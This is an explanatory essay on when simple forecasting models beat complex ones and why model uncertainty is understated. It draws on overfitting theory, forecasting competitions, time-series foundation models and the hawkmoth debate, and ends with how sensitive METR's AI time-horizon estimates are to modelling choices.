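For a model with 2 parameters and one with 10, the last column of the table shows how much the simple model's squared bias can exceed the complex model's before the simple model loses its advantage.

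| Observations | Noise variance | Variance, 2 parameters | Variance, 10 parameters | Extra squared bias the simple model can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

With 20 observations and a noise variance of 1, the simple model can be systematically off by about 0.63 (the square root of 0.4) and still predict as well as an unbiased complex model. With 200 observations, it can be off by only 0.2. A false model can therefore forecast better than a true one, but this advantage shrinks with more data and grows with more noise.

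Knowledge of the subject can reduce the variance without adding much bias. Box gave the example of a stirred tank whose output depends on what flowed into it at many earlier times. An experimenter could estimate a separate parameter for each of those times. But someone who knows how mixing works would expect the influence of past inputs to fade by a constant fraction at each step, and could describe the pattern with two parameters.

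### Overfitting

The modeller sees only the residuals, and least squares makes those as small as possible. For the linear models above, the average squared residual is expected to be

bias² + σ²(1 − p/n),

while the expected squared error on new observations at the same inputs is

bias² + σ²(1 + p/n).

Each added parameter makes the fit look better by σ²/n, even if it contributes nothing, and makes the forecast worse by the same amount.

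Suppose that, in the earlier case of 20 observations, the complex model has no bias and the simple one has a squared bias of 0.2. On the data used to fit them, the simple model's average squared residual is about 1.1 and the complex model's is 0.5. On new data, the simple model's squared error is 1.3 and the complex model's is 1.5. An analyst who judged the models by their fit would choose the worse forecaster. The complex model's spare parameters have reproduced noise that won't recur, which statisticians call overfitting.

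Box's cycle of examining residuals and adding what is missing does not protect against overfitting, because an overfitted model has small residuals. Analysts usually guard against it with cross-validation, fitting the model to part of the data and measuring its errors on the rest.

### Equal weights and equal shares

An extreme way to avoid estimation error is to give every predictor equal weight instead of estimating the weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) examined rules that do this by putting all the predictors on a common scale and adding them up. The person making the rule only has to know which predictors matter and whether each one raises or lowers the outcome. Dawes compared such rules with expert judgement and with regression, which estimates the best weight for each predictor. The table gives the correlation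 between prediction and outcome (1 would be perfect) in three of his examples.

| Outcome | People | Predictors | Average judge | Equal weights | Regression, data used to fit it | Regression, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.33–0.37 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

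Regression clearly predicted better than equal weights in the sample of 861 patients, and its performance held up on new cases. In the two smaller samples, it predicted better than equal weights on the data used to fit it but worse under cross-validation. Dawes estimated that regression needs about 15 to 20 observations per predictor to do better than equal weights. The patient sample had 78 per predictor, while the Illinois student sample had only 9. The Oregon sample had 37, but the cross-validated weights were fitted on half of it, so the number per predictor was close to Dawes's threshold.

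Equal weights did well partly because they caused little bias. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80, although the weights are reversed. Getting a sign wrong does much more harm. The rules also depended on people to choose sensible predictors first, and Dawes thought this was where experts were useful.

The standard theory of portfolio choice calculates the best share for each asset from its average return, its variability and how it moves with every other asset. An investor choosing among 25 assets has to estimate 25 averages, 25 variances and 300 covariances from past prices. The simple alternative is to put an equal share of the money in each asset. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 models of portfolio choice on seven datasets, using returns that were not used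 to make the estimates. None of the 14 was consistently better than equal shares, whether measured by return per unit of risk, the value of the portfolio to a cautious investor or the amount of trading required. Using parameters typical of the American stock market, they calculated that the standard model and its extensions would need about 250 years of monthly data to beat equal shares for 25 assets, and about 500 years for 50. Few markets would stay the same for that long.

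### Reviews and competitions

These examples could be unusual. For *Simple versus complex forecasting* (2015), Green and Armstrong collected every comparison they could find, 97 in total from 32 papers. In 84% of the comparisons, the simple method was about as accurate as the complex one or more accurate. In the 25 papers that gave numbers, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average.

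Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, so their comparison of simple and complex methods is not a comparison of models with few and many variables.

One simple method for forecasting American presidential elections is an equal-weight model that uses all 27 variables from nine established regression models. Its error was 48% lower than that of the typical original model. This result fits the formula for variance well, because the equal-weight model has many variables but hardly any estimated weights.

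The review is weaker evidence than its totals suggest. Green and Armstrong rated the methods themselves, called their assessments crude and did not claim to have found every study. They counted ties in favour of simplicity. They also often compared simple methods with the average complex one, although a forecaster who could recognise a good complex method would use that instead.

Forecasting competitions are a better test, because the organisers withhold the outcomes until the entries are in. The best-known are the Makridakis competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. In the first, published in 1982, entrants' methods forecast up to 1,001 economic and business series. Green and Armstrong calculate that the two simplest suitable methods had percentage errors 34% lower than the more complex ones. One repeated the last value after adjusting for the season, and the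 other was exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives less weight to older ones. The simple methods' errors were 27% lower in the second competition (1993) but only about 1% lower in the third (2000). Green and Armstrong presume that contestants had learned by then to avoid the complex methods that failed badly.

Complex methods won the later competitions. The fourth, held in 2018, had 100,000 time series. Its winner, Slawek Smyl, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, and the runners-up used machine learning to weight standard methods for each series. The fifth, in 2020, used the daily sales of thousands of Walmart products. Its winner averaged several machine-learning models built from decision trees, but fewer than one team in ten beat the best exponential-smoothing benchmark.

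Unlike most of the earlier methods, these winners estimated many of their parameters from all the series together. This helped because, in the formula pσ²/n, a large p adds little error if n is very large too. Related series aren't independent, so a thousand of them contain less information than a thousand independent series would, but still far more than a single series.

The gain in accuracy over simpler methods was modest. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, rescored the leading entries on 1,000 of the monthly series from the fourth competition. On a scale where a seasonally adjusted "no change" forecast scores 1 and lower is better, Smyl's hybrid scored 0.848 and the runners-up 0.831. A plain average of three classical methods scored 0.868, achieving most of the improvement over "no change" without any machine learning.

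### Large pretrained models

Developers have since pooled far more data. A time-series foundation model is a large neural network trained on a huge collection of series. Users apply it to a new series without re-estimating any parameters. Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, has about 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion data points.

On public benchmarks, pretrained forecasting models beat simple baselines by a wide margin. The baseline is usually the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, such as last December's sales for this December. *fev-bench* (2025) reported that, on a reduced version of its benchmark, Amazon's pretrained Chronos-2 had 51% less error than this baseline, compared with 31% less for automatic ARIMA, a classical method that predicts from past values and past errors. The ranking changes quickly. *TabPFN-3.5*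 (2026), a developer's report from September, listed TimesFM-3 among the models ahead of the developer's own entry on the full benchmark.

Such scores may overstate a model's accuracy, because the model may have been trained on the same series used to test it. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a finding that only about 6% of the 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 of these models appeared in none of the models' training data. They avoided the problem by generating 7,200 new series from nine known processes, and they set their main protocol before making any forecasts.

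At a horizon of 12 steps, TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and series length, and five classical methods shared the other 20. But TimesFM-3 was the safer choice because its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in at least one combination. Much of this gap came from strongly seasonal series with only two years of monthly data. On one such process, TimesFM-3's error was 42% lower than automatic ARIMA's with two years of data, but ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate with at least four years.

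When there is little data, a simple rule can forecast better than a procedure that searches for the correct model. Ebrahim and colleagues generated seasonal data from an exponential-smoothing process and gave an automatic procedure 24 months of it to find and fit the right model. The procedure's error was 2.7 times that of the seasonal naive rule. With so little data, it never selected a seasonal model, so it left out the seasonal pattern that the naive rule copied.

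They also tested the methods on 101 American macroeconomic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends. ARIMA had the lowest average error, but its difference from TimesFM-3 was not statistically significant. The test is small but provides a useful check on the benchmark scores.

*When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) compared older pretrained models with four classical methods on 30 datasets to find how much data the classical methods need to catch up. The pretrained models stayed ahead at every amount of training data on 16 datasets. The classical methods overtook them with at most 5% of the data on 6 datasets, and needed at least 20% on the other 8. Adjusting the pretrained models' parameters to the series at hand (fine-tuning) usually improved the forecasts little, and on one short series it raised the error by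 52%. Fine-tuning on a short series brings back the variance that pretraining had avoided.

### Which conditions favour which model

The usual advice is to use simple models when data are scarce or noisy or the process is changing, and complex models when there are many related series and the process is stable. The evidence supports this for models fitted to the series being forecast. With few observations or a lot of noise, estimating each parameter adds substantial error to the forecast. If the process changes, a detailed model may rely on relationships that no longer hold, and discarding the old data to avoid this leaves fewer observations.

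Pretrained models complicate the advice, because they have hundreds of millions of parameters and still do well on short series. The important factor is how much a forecaster has to estimate from the relevant data. A user of TimesFM-3 estimates nothing from the new series, much as Dawes's equal weights require no estimates. Both use information from elsewhere, TimesFM-3 from other series and equal weights from people's knowledge of the subject. This may also be why Jerome and Simon expected noisy series to favour classical methods but found no support for it. The classical methods caught up earliest on smooth, persistent series, where a simple extrapolation is hard to beat.

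Data from other cases help only if the new case resembles them. Someone forecasting next month's sales of a new soft drink can use data on thousands of other products. When an event has no close precedent, forecasters have few observations and no large set of similar cases from which to estimate a complex model's parameters.

Forecasters also cannot easily tell in advance which method will forecast best. Jerome and Simon trained a machine-learning model to predict, from four features of a dataset, whether and when the simple methods would catch up. It was right 40% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer would have been right 53%. They recommend a small trial on the data in question, except for short seasonal series, where they would start with a pretrained model.

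### When the process changes

Using a simpler model doesn't reduce the error caused by a change in the relation being modeled. Suppose a model has no bias, and the true relation shifts by an amount d after the last observation. The model is now biased by d, which adds d² to its expected squared error whether it has 2 parameters or 10, because having fewer parameters reduces only the variance.

A simple method can also adapt slowly. Ebrahim and colleagues generated series whose seasonal pattern drifts and tested Theta, a simple classical method that estimates one fixed seasonal pattern from the whole history. Its scaled error was 1.94 with 48 months of data and 4.16 with 200 months. The extra data made it worse because they reflected a seasonal pattern that no longer held. The seasonal naive rule, which is also simple, did much better because it uses only the last twelve months.

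Complex models can fail in the same way. On the macroeconomic series, TimesFM-3's average error was high partly because it extended a few recent movements too far, such as the cuts in short-term interest rates in 2024.

### Fitting and extrapolating

Box's formula gives the average variance over the region that the data cover. A forecast usually lies outside that region, where a parameter can add far more variance.

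Suppose a forecaster has 20 monthly observations with a noise variance of 1 and wants a prediction for month 40. If she fits a straight line, which has two parameters, the variance of the fitted values averages 0.1 over the 20 months and rises to about 1.4 at month 40. Adding a third parameter for curvature raises the average only to 0.15, but it raises the variance at month 40 to about 41. The curved model's typical estimation error there is more than six times the standard deviation of the noise.

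Leaving out the curvature can also lead to large forecast errors. Suppose the true relation bends so slightly that the best straight line typically misses it by 0.22 during the first 20 months. The straight and curved models would then predict equally well over that period. By month 40, the straight line would be off by about 6.3, roughly the same as the curved model's typical error. A bend that small is about as large as the uncertainty in estimating it, so the forecaster couldn't reliably detect it in 20 observations.

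The same thing happens with growth that has a ceiling. For example, two quantities might both start at 1 with the same underlying growth rate, but one doubles every year without limit while the other has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the difference is 3%, which ordinary measurement error could hide. After fifteen years one quantity is 34 times the other.

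More sophisticated methods can also extrapolate badly. Decision trees predict by averaging outcomes from their training data, so on a rising series they can't forecast a value above the highest one in that data. In Jerome and Simon's comparison, a tree-based method was the best of the four low-compute methods on 6 of the 30 datasets but had the worst average error. Ebrahim and colleagues gave three pretrained models a growth curve that had levelled off near 200 and had them forecast the next 48 steps. All three forecast a decline, and by the last step TimesFM-3's average forecast was 128. Repeating the last value would have been much more accurate.

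A forecaster who sees only the first five years of the growth example can't use the fit to choose between the two curves. Choosing between them requires information from outside the series, such as the number of possible customers for a product, which limits its sales long before their growth starts to slow.

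## Why can a model's stated uncertainty be too small?

A model's stated uncertainty is usually the spread of its output when the modeller varies some of the inputs. If the answer depends on something the modeller held fixed or left out, the spread can be too narrow and centred on the wrong value.

The physicist Lord Kelvin made this kind of error when he estimated the age of the Earth. He assumed that the Earth started out molten and that heat has since moved through its interior only by conduction. He then calculated the age from the melting point of rock, how well rock conducts heat and how fast the temperature rises with depth. In 1862 he gave a range of 20 to 400 million years, because he knew these quantities only roughly. By 1897 he had better measurements of rock and narrowed the range to 20 to 40 million years, but the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. The new measurements had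 reduced his uncertainty about the parameters, but he couldn't learn from them that hot rock deep in the Earth slowly rises and carries heat with it.

### What the spread covers

In the earlier example, a quantity needs four doublings, and the Monte Carlo simulation varied only the doubling time, from four to eight months. An analyst might also be unsure how many doublings are needed, or whether the pace will hold. The table shows the forecast in each case.

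| Assumption | Median (months) | 80% interval (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Four doublings at a steady pace | 24 | 18–30 |
| Three, four or five doublings, equally likely, at a steady pace | 23 | 16–34 |
| Four doublings, each taking 20% longer than the one before | 32 | 24–41 |

The analyst had treated a guess as a known number, which is an ordinary oversight. In the second row, that number is also drawn at random, which makes the interval nearly 50% wider.

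The model in the third row has a different structure, in which each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, all four take T × (1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + 1.2³), or about 5.4T instead of 4T. This moves the median past the end of the original interval. If growth slows like this, the original "80%" interval contains the true date only about 42% of the time.

More data about the doubling time can make the forecast more misleading. Suppose the analyst learns that the first doubling takes between 5.9 and 6.1 months. The steady model then gives a range less than a month wide, centred on month 24, but the true date is around month 32.

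### Leaving model-land

In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) use "model-land" to mean the imaginary world in which all of a model's assumptions hold. In model-land, if 90% of the simulation runs finish by month 30, the probability of finishing by month 30 is 90%. They point out that anyone who reads the same figure as a real-world probability implicitly assumes that the model's structure is perfect.

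They worried most about what they called a Big Surprise, an important event that the model cannot simulate. Before 2007, many central banks used economic models with no financial sector, because the modellers assumed that markets were efficient. A banking collapse may have been impossible in those models, however many times the economists ran them. Adding a financial sector afterwards fixes that omission but doesn't protect against other omissions.

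How a forecaster can get out of model-land depends on the task. Thompson and Smith called a task weather-like if the same forecasting system makes many forecasts and their outcomes are soon known. A weather model that runs every six hours for five years produces about 7,300 forecasts to compare with what happened. Forecasting the daily price of oil is also weather-like. In a climate-like task there may be only one forecast, or the system may change so much between forecasts that the old results are little help in judging the new one. Their examples of climate-like tasks include forecasting how Greece leaving the euro would affect the currency, and forecasting the hottest day of 2099 in an Oxford college.

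For weather-like tasks, modellers can correct understated uncertainty by repeatedly testing the model on outcomes they haven't seen. If its 80% intervals contain the outcome only 60% of the time, they can widen the intervals until they contain it 80% of the time. They can also find out where the model stops being useful. For example, a weather model run a year ahead gives less information than a record of past temperatures for that date. Thompson and Smith described using this kind of knowledge with a network of aid charities that has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money. For a heatwave in Pakistan, forecasters could give a reasonably confident warning several days ahead. For some other hazards, Thompson and Smith expected to tell the charities to ignore the forecast and decide on other grounds. They thought it was nonsense to use a misleading forecast just because it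 was the best available.

Climate-like tasks don't allow such tests, so experts have to judge how far to trust the model. They can examine how well it reproduces the past and which processes it lacks, then estimate the chance that the real outcome will fall outside its range. In 2013, the models used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a central 90% range for the global temperature in 2100, but the panel judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. (The panel's word was "likely", which it defines as at least 66%.) Expert judgement alone raised the chance of an outcome outside the range from 10% to about 33%, a larger change than most refinements to the models could produce.

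The second way out is much less reliable than the first. As Thompson and Smith noted, the experts who made the IPCC's judgement had worked on the models, and nobody can score the judgement until 2100. Structured methods help a little. Roger Cooke's, for example, tests experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well, but doing well on those questions may not make an expert good at judging an event with no precedent.

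Thompson and Smith also suggested that a modelling team ask itself whether, with a hundred times the resources, it would refine the probabilities from its current model or build a better model. If it would build a better one, it has reason to doubt that its current probabilities apply to the real world.

### A slightly wrong equation

A modeller might reply that a model only slightly wrong about the system should be only slightly wrong about the probabilities. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, tested this with an imaginary pond of fish. Let r be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster predicts next week's share with a standard equation called the logistic map:

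next r = 4r(1 − r).

The fish actually follow a slightly different equation:

next r = 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5)r(1 − 2r² + r³).

Over one week, the two never differ by more than 0.005. The table follows both from a starting value of 0.3.

| Week | Forecaster's equation | True equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

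Part of this is ordinary chaos (the butterfly effect), in which a tiny difference in the starting point grows until the two paths no longer resemble each other. Weather forecasters deal with it by running a model from many slightly different starting points and reporting the share of runs that end in each outcome. Frigg and colleagues had their forecaster use the same method. They took 1,024 starting points close to the true one, ran them all through both equations and counted how many landed in each of 32 equal intervals.

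The two sets of results overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped, so the forecaster gave very low probabilities to outcomes that were likely. The exercise was repeated from 2,048 different starts to check that this was not bad luck. At eight weeks, the forecaster's probabilities were in line with the true ones in only about a quarter of the cases and seriously misleading in almost half.

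In this system a small gap doubles each week on average, so a gap of 0.005 grows to the size of the whole range in about eight weeks. The cloud of starting points spreads at the same rate, but it began narrower than the error in the equation, so it never grew wide enough to cover that error.

#### The casino

Even the four-week forecasts were bad enough to bankrupt someone who relied on them. In a second experiment, the forecaster runs a casino that takes bets on which of the 32 intervals the population will be in after four weeks. A winning bet pays the stake divided by the forecast probability, which is fair if the forecast is right. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each and know nothing that the forecaster doesn't. One always bets a tenth of his money on outcomes with a stated probability above a half, the next on those between a quarter and a half, and so on down to the least likely.

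After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their original money and the other two were broke. Frigg and colleagues then gave the casino £1 million and ran it from 2,048 different starting points. Most of the casinos failed within a few rounds, and the last closed after 40 rounds.

The losses come mainly from outcomes that the model wrongly treats as rare. If the model gives an outcome a probability of 1 in 200 and its real probability is 1 in 20, a gambler who bets £1 on it at the model's odds gets back £10 on average. An insurer who prices policies from a slightly wrong model can lose money in the same way as the casino.

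#### How general is the effect?

Frigg and colleagues called this the hawkmoth effect and argued that it is probably common. Their argument relies on structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small change to its equations changes its paths only a little. The mathematician Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that some systems cannot be approximated by a stable one. Frigg and colleagues concluded that modellers should assume their nonlinear models are unstable until they can show otherwise. They admitted that the step from instability to misleading probabilities was plausible but not rigorously proved.

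Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Eric Winsberg replied in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017). They accepted that errors in a model's structure sometimes seem to ruin forecasts faster than ordinary chaos does, and asked how common this is. They argued that lacking structural stability is different from being chaotic. In a chaotic system, almost any small error in the starting point soon becomes large. A system lacks structural stability if arbitrarily small changes to its equations can alter the overall pattern of its paths. This definition doesn't specify how many of the changes do harm, how much harm they do or how soon. They also considered the logistic map atypical. It is certainly an extreme choice, since 4 is the largest multiplier that keeps the population within the pond's capacity.

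Frigg and Smith replied in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022) that these criticisms fail. They restated their claim as a conditional, that if a model is structurally unstable, errors in its structure limit in principle how good its probabilities can be. Vincent Lam remarked in *Climate modelling and structural stability* (2021) that people use the term "hawkmoth effect" a bit loosely, which may explain some of the disagreement.

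The fish pond example shows that a model can be nearly right about the next step and still give disastrous probabilities a few steps later. Neither the example nor the theorems show how often this happens, so the critics seem right that nobody has shown the effect to be typical. A forecaster has to look for evidence about the particular system. The dispute also matters less for simple growth models than it might seem. The doubling example has no chaos in it, and its interval still failed because the pace of growth changed.

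### The chance that the argument itself is flawed

The problem is worst when a calculation produces a very small probability. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg discussed this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which was partly about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Physicists had argued that the chance of its causing a catastrophe was minute. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that such a figure is the probability of disaster *if the argument is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the argument. The full probability is

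P(X) = P(X given A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X given A flawed) × P(A flawed).

Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, but the argument behind it has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if the argument is flawed. The case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, roughly a thousand times the calculated figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possible flaw.

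| Change to the example | Total risk, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 1.001 |
| Calculated risk falls to one in a trillion | 1.000 |
| Chance of a flaw falls to one in ten thousand | 0.101 |

More precise calculation barely reduces the risk estimate here, while checking the argument for flaws reduces it nearly tenfold. A flaw can be in the theory, the model built from it or the arithmetic. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

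A flaw could also mean the true risk is lower than calculated. But a risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion and can rise by much more, so allowing for flaws nearly always raises a tiny probability. This adjustment matters much less for moderate probabilities. If the calculated risk is 10%, a one in a thousand chance of a flaw can change the total by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

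The risk if the argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate. Finding a mistake in a safety calculation would not be evidence that the machine is dangerous, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. People have to estimate this risk from whatever else they know about the danger, which is often very little. Someone who assumes a large value can make any strange catastrophe look worth worrying about. The formula therefore can't give a reliable total, but it does show why people shouldn't treat a calculated "one in a billion" as the total risk.

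The same reasoning applies to ordinary intervals. Suppose the IPCC models' 90% range has a 90% chance of containing the real temperature if the models' shared structure is sound, and no chance if it is flawed. For the temperature to have a one-third chance of falling outside the range, the chance of a flaw would have to be about 26%. It would have to be higher if the range could still contain the temperature by luck when the structure is flawed.

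A second argument for the same conclusion can greatly lower the estimated risk. If it also has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and its flaws are independent of the first one's, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk is one in a thousand when both are flawed, the total risk falls to about two in a billion. But if the arguments share some assumptions, so that the second has a 10% chance of being flawed whenever the first is, the total is about one in ten million, roughly fifty times as high.

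### Averaging several models

Forecasters who distrust any single model structure often combine several. In the doubling example, an analyst could give the steady and slowing versions equal weight and draw half the runs from each. The 80% interval becomes about 19 to 39 months, which allows for either version. Combining the whole distributions matters because averaging only the two medians would give 28 months and lose the useful information about how much the versions disagree.

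Averaging also reduces error when the models' mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose each model is typically off by 10 months, with errors that average zero, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The average of n models is then typically off by

10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

| Number of models | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 months | 10 months |
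| 4 | 5 months | 7.9 months |
| 100 | 1 month | 7.1 months |

With a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred models is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. The analyst may not notice, because the hundred results would scatter around their own average by about 7 months. If she treated them as independent, she would divide this by the square root of 100 and report a typical error of 0.7 months, a tenth of the real one. Correlations like this are common, since modellers read the same papers, fit the same data and sometimes borrow each other's code.

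Frigg and colleagues had a more basic objection. To average properly, one would need a list of all possible models and a probability for each, and they doubted that anyone can even define such a list. An analyst can spread probability over a parameter's range because a parameter is a number, but a model's structure is a whole function, and there is no standard way to spread probability over all functions. In practice people average the models that happen to exist, so they have good reason not to treat the result as the true probability, especially under deep uncertainty, when experts can't agree on the candidates. Averaging can still improve on a single model. The analyst who combined two structures left out the possibility that growth stops before the fourth doubling, but her interval is better than either of the originals if she doesn't know which structure is right.

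### Agreement among models

Levins thought that if several models with different simplifications give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. He described truth as "the intersection of independent lies". Orzack and Sober objected that if all the models are false, they may agree because of something they share rather than because of a fact about nature.

Agreement among models is stronger evidence when the models could have disagreed. Suppose a model supports a claim 80% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. Support from one such model doubles the odds that the claim is true. Support from three independent ones multiplies the odds by eight, which raises a 50% probability to 89%. If all three share the assumption that determines their answer, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability rises only to 67%.

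Kelvin's young Earth seemed to have independent support. He and others calculated how long the Sun could have shone if its heat came from slow contraction, and they also got some tens of millions of years. The two calculations concerned different bodies and different physics, but both assumed that no large source of heat remained undiscovered. In fact, nuclear fusion powers the Sun and radioactive decay heats the Earth, although Kelvin's assumption about conduction was the larger error in his estimate of the Earth's age.

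Agreement between models is most informative when they differ on the assumption that people doubt. Ten models that all assume steady growth can agree closely on a date, but their agreement is no evidence that growth will be steady. It would be much more reassuring if one model that assumed a slowdown gave nearly the same date.

### Widening intervals by judgement

Forecasters can also widen an interval to allow for structures that nobody has listed, which averaging can't do. The IPCC's judgement implies that a true 90% range would be about 1.7 times as wide as the models' range, if its distribution is bell-shaped.

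Widening an interval doesn't move its centre, though, so when the likely errors are all in the same direction, shifting the forecast helps more. Stretching the original doubling forecast by a factor of 1.7 gives about 13 to 35 months. If growth slows as in the third row of the earlier table, this interval contains the true date about 62% of the time, up from 42% but still well short of 80%. It also starts at month 13, although four doublings take at least 16 months under either structure.

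Frigg and colleagues tried a form of widening in their casino. They set a minimum on the probability used to calculate payouts, so that with a minimum of 20% no bet could pay more than five times the stake. A minimum of 5% reduced the number of winning gamblers from seven to two, 10% reduced it to one, and 20% to none. The adjusted figures are no longer probabilities, because the chances of an event happening and not happening can add up to more than one, and Frigg and colleagues left open how to make decisions with them. They could test different minimums to see which kept the casino solvent, but a forecaster with a climate-like task has no such feedback and has to guess how much to widen. Widening too much makes the interval so wide that no outcome could count against it.

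### Auditing the assumptions

Andrea Saltelli and many colleagues proposed a more direct approach in a 2020 *Nature* manifesto, *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*. They asked modellers to vary everything uncertain at once, avoid complexity that the evidence doesn't support, explain how their own interests and choices framed the question, consider how a number might mislead its users, and admit what they don't know. Their approach, called sensitivity auditing, extends sensitivity analysis from a model's inputs to the whole process that produced the model, including who chose the assumptions and why.

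One example is the model that the US Department of Energy used for the nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain. It had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, and regulators wanted it to cover a million years. Yet one crucial quantity, the time water takes to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand, and detail elsewhere in the model could do little to make up for that.

An audit is good at finding numbers that a modeller fixed without a good reason, such as the four doublings in the earlier example, and it gives outsiders something definite to dispute. It doesn't estimate the probability that the model's structure is wrong, and auditors trained in the same field as the modellers may find the same assumptions natural. They can also consider only possibilities that somebody has thought of. In 1895, two years before Kelvin published his narrowest range, his former assistant,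 the engineer John Perry, examined the assumption about conduction. He calculated that if heat moved more easily through the Earth's interior than through its crust, the Earth could be two or three billion years old. Perry's audit was excellent, but he could not have asked about radioactivity, which Henri Becquerel discovered in 1896.

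## How far do AI timeline models depend on their assumptions?

An AI timeline model estimates when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. In Thompson and Smith's terms, this is a climate-like task because there is only one outcome and people have to act on the forecast before anyone can score it. Some of the best-known models come from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group starts with measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks. It then extends the trend to a level its forecasters think is enough for some milestone, such as doing all the coding at a leading AI company.

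The forecast date depends on the measurements, the shape of the curve used to extrapolate from them, the level chosen for the milestone, and how much AI is assumed to speed up its own development. Some of these affect the date far more than others.

### A time horizon is the output of a model

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If a system has a 50% time horizon of one hour, it should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In a METR note (2026), one of the measure's developers cautions that the time horizon is not how long the system can work on its own, and that many readers overstate the measure's precision.

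METR has about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. It has each system attempt each task several times, and then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1 and a tenth when β = 0.6.

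The fitted curve can differ noticeably from the raw results. In March 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best system it had tested, at 59 minutes. Yet *How to game the METR plot* points out that the system succeeded almost 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. It failed every task of two to four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how much modelling choices affect time horizon estimates. METR had been penalising steep curves by mistake, and removing the penalty in March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. METR also tested other reasonable choices, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

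| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (after the March correction) | 12 hours |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjust for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Both of the last two | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is odd because better performance leads to a shorter horizon. The curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fit shallower. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and METR has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve at that end.

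The fall in the third row comes almost entirely from a handful of AI research tasks at which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic, the model's developer, told METR that it had not used these tasks in training. The adjustment for task lengths is very rough, but the tasks with the longest recorded lengths probably do include many overestimates, because recorded lengths are imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual human completion times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses, used where nobody has completed the task, are within a factor of four.

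METR also tested its curves on task families left out of the fit. The version that predicted best used one value of β for all systems. Estimating a separate value for each system added more error than it removed, just as estimated weights predicted less accurately than Dawes's equal weights.

Most of these alternatives fall within METR's margins of error, which often run from half to twice the estimate. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice about curves.

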